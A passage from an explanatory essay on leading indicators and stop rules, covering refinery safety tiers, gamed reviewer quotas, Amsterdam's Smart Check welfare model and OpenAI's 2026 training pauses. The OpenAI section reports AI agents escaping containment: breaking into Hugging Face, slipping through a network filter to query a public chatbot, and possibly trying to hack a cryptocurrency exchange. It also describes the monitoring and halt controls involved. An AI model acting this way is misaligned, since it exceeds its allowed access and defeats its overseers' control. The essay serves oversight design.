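After the investigation, the American Petroleum Institute published a standard in 2010 that sorts indicators into four tiers. The top two tiers count large and small releases of dangerous material. The third counts events that put demands on a safety system, such as a relief valve opening, and the fourth covers routine measures such as overdue inspections. The lower tiers contain far more events, so a plant can see a trend in them without waiting for a disaster.

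Some evidence suggests that such measures predict trouble. In *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011), Kongsvik, Johnsen and Sklet compared Norwegian offshore installations and found that those where workers rated safety worse tended to have more leaks the following year. But a leak is only a precursor to a major accident, and old equipment could cause both the leaks and the poor ratings. Explosions are too rare for a similar study to show much about them.

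A leading indicator can also change in response to the failures it is meant to predict. Lingard, Hallowell and colleagues followed a large construction project in *Leading or lagging?* (2017) and found that safety activities such as team briefings changed after injuries as well as before them. Managers pay more attention after an accident and relax when things go well. The number of planted-error tests could follow the same pattern if an agency tests its reviewers only after a scandal, which is a good reason to set the test schedule in advance.

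This research supports using an early alarm to start an inspection or slow expansion, and waiting for stronger evidence before taking the most expensive measures. None of it gives a number at which a refinery, let alone a benefits office, should shut down.

### When staff manage the number

Suppose a manager worries that reviewers approve everything and tells them to override 5% of outputs. Busy reviewers can meet the quota by overriding every twentieth case without reading any. If 400 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, they will correct 20 errors and spoil 480 good decisions. That leaves 860 people with a wrong result, compared with 400 if nobody had reviewed anything.

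Planted cases can be used to detect reviewers who override at random. Reviewers who override 5% of cases at random will change about 5% of the planted errors and about 5% of the planted correct cases. Equal rates mean that their decisions don't depend on whether a case contains an error.

Planted-error tests are also open to manipulation once a bad result can freeze a popular project. A manager who must stop deployment when reviewers catch only 31 errors has a reason to choose easier errors or tell reviewers when the test is coming. Results that stay at 32 or 33 month after month should raise suspicion, because chance would normally spread them more widely. The outside team that runs the test should therefore report the raw counts itself, and nobody's pay should depend on them. Keeping a few measurements, such as occasional blind reviews, out of the performance system also helps.

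### Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot

Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a machine-learning model, to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation, but stopped it before full deployment. According to the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, the model was trained on past cases and used 15 data points, and an employee checked the applications it selected.

The model was biased in early tests, so the city revised it and piloted the new version on real applications. Some biases remained, including one against women. The city judged the pilot's results neither fair nor effective enough and scrapped the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, which describes an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city based its decision on those results, not on overloaded reviewers.

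The revision did not solve the problem for live applicants, which shows the risk of setting limits only on test data. The case also shows why a pilot should have an end date. The city promised in the register entry to decide after the pilot whether the new way of working was better for its residents. Continuing therefore required a new decision, whereas Michigan's fraud software ran until somebody stopped it.

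The word "better" leaves room for argument, especially after a city has spent years and a lot of money on a project. A numerical limit, such as the largest acceptable gap between men's and women's rates of wrongful selection, would leave less. The pilot also has to be large enough to test whether the gap is within that limit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 15%, a city would need about 690 men and 690 women whose applications were in order.

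### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI had set a rule for stopping a month before it needed one. After its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, it had paused some training for two weeks and expanded its monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

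This rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue, which makes sense when a missed alarm could do far more harm than a pause. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

On 20 September, an AI agent training on a search task with a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filter and sent questions to a public chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If this was a highest-priority alert, they took five times as long as the August rule allowed.

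OpenAI began the wider pause because an assumption had failed, rather than because of known damage. Its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe enough, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring detected the escape, but the first assumption had failed. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. A control chart would have been the wrong method here, because the expected number of escapes was zero and a single one disproved the assumption.

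OpenAI also said it would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and running more simulated attacks. It ended the pause on 1 October, after adding blocks in two independent layers, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

The summer pause followed an attack on another company, so OpenAI acted on a weaker signal in September. That is an improvement, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, points out that the second escape also suggests the August safeguards were insufficient. Kahn adds that the research firm Transluce had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. The known incident may therefore not have been the only one.

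OpenAI later described a central halt system in its *Control Room*. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if Control Room itself fails. According to 日本時事新聞, the halt takes place in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function.

The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to stop. If staff had spent two of the two and a half hours in September deciding whether to stop, a faster switch could have saved at most half an hour. An organization should time the two stages separately, from alert to decision and from decision to halt, and practise both. A drill might have revealed before 20 September that the automatic stop didn't work. California's governor took a similar view in an order signed two days before the incident, which directs state officials to advance a kill switch for the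 most advanced models and check regularly that it works.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which appeared during the pause, goes further and argues that companies should have to document safety before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Missing evidence would then be enough to stop the work. The decision would still rest largely with the company that the delay would set back. An internal advisory group may review OpenAI's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but both belong to the same organization.
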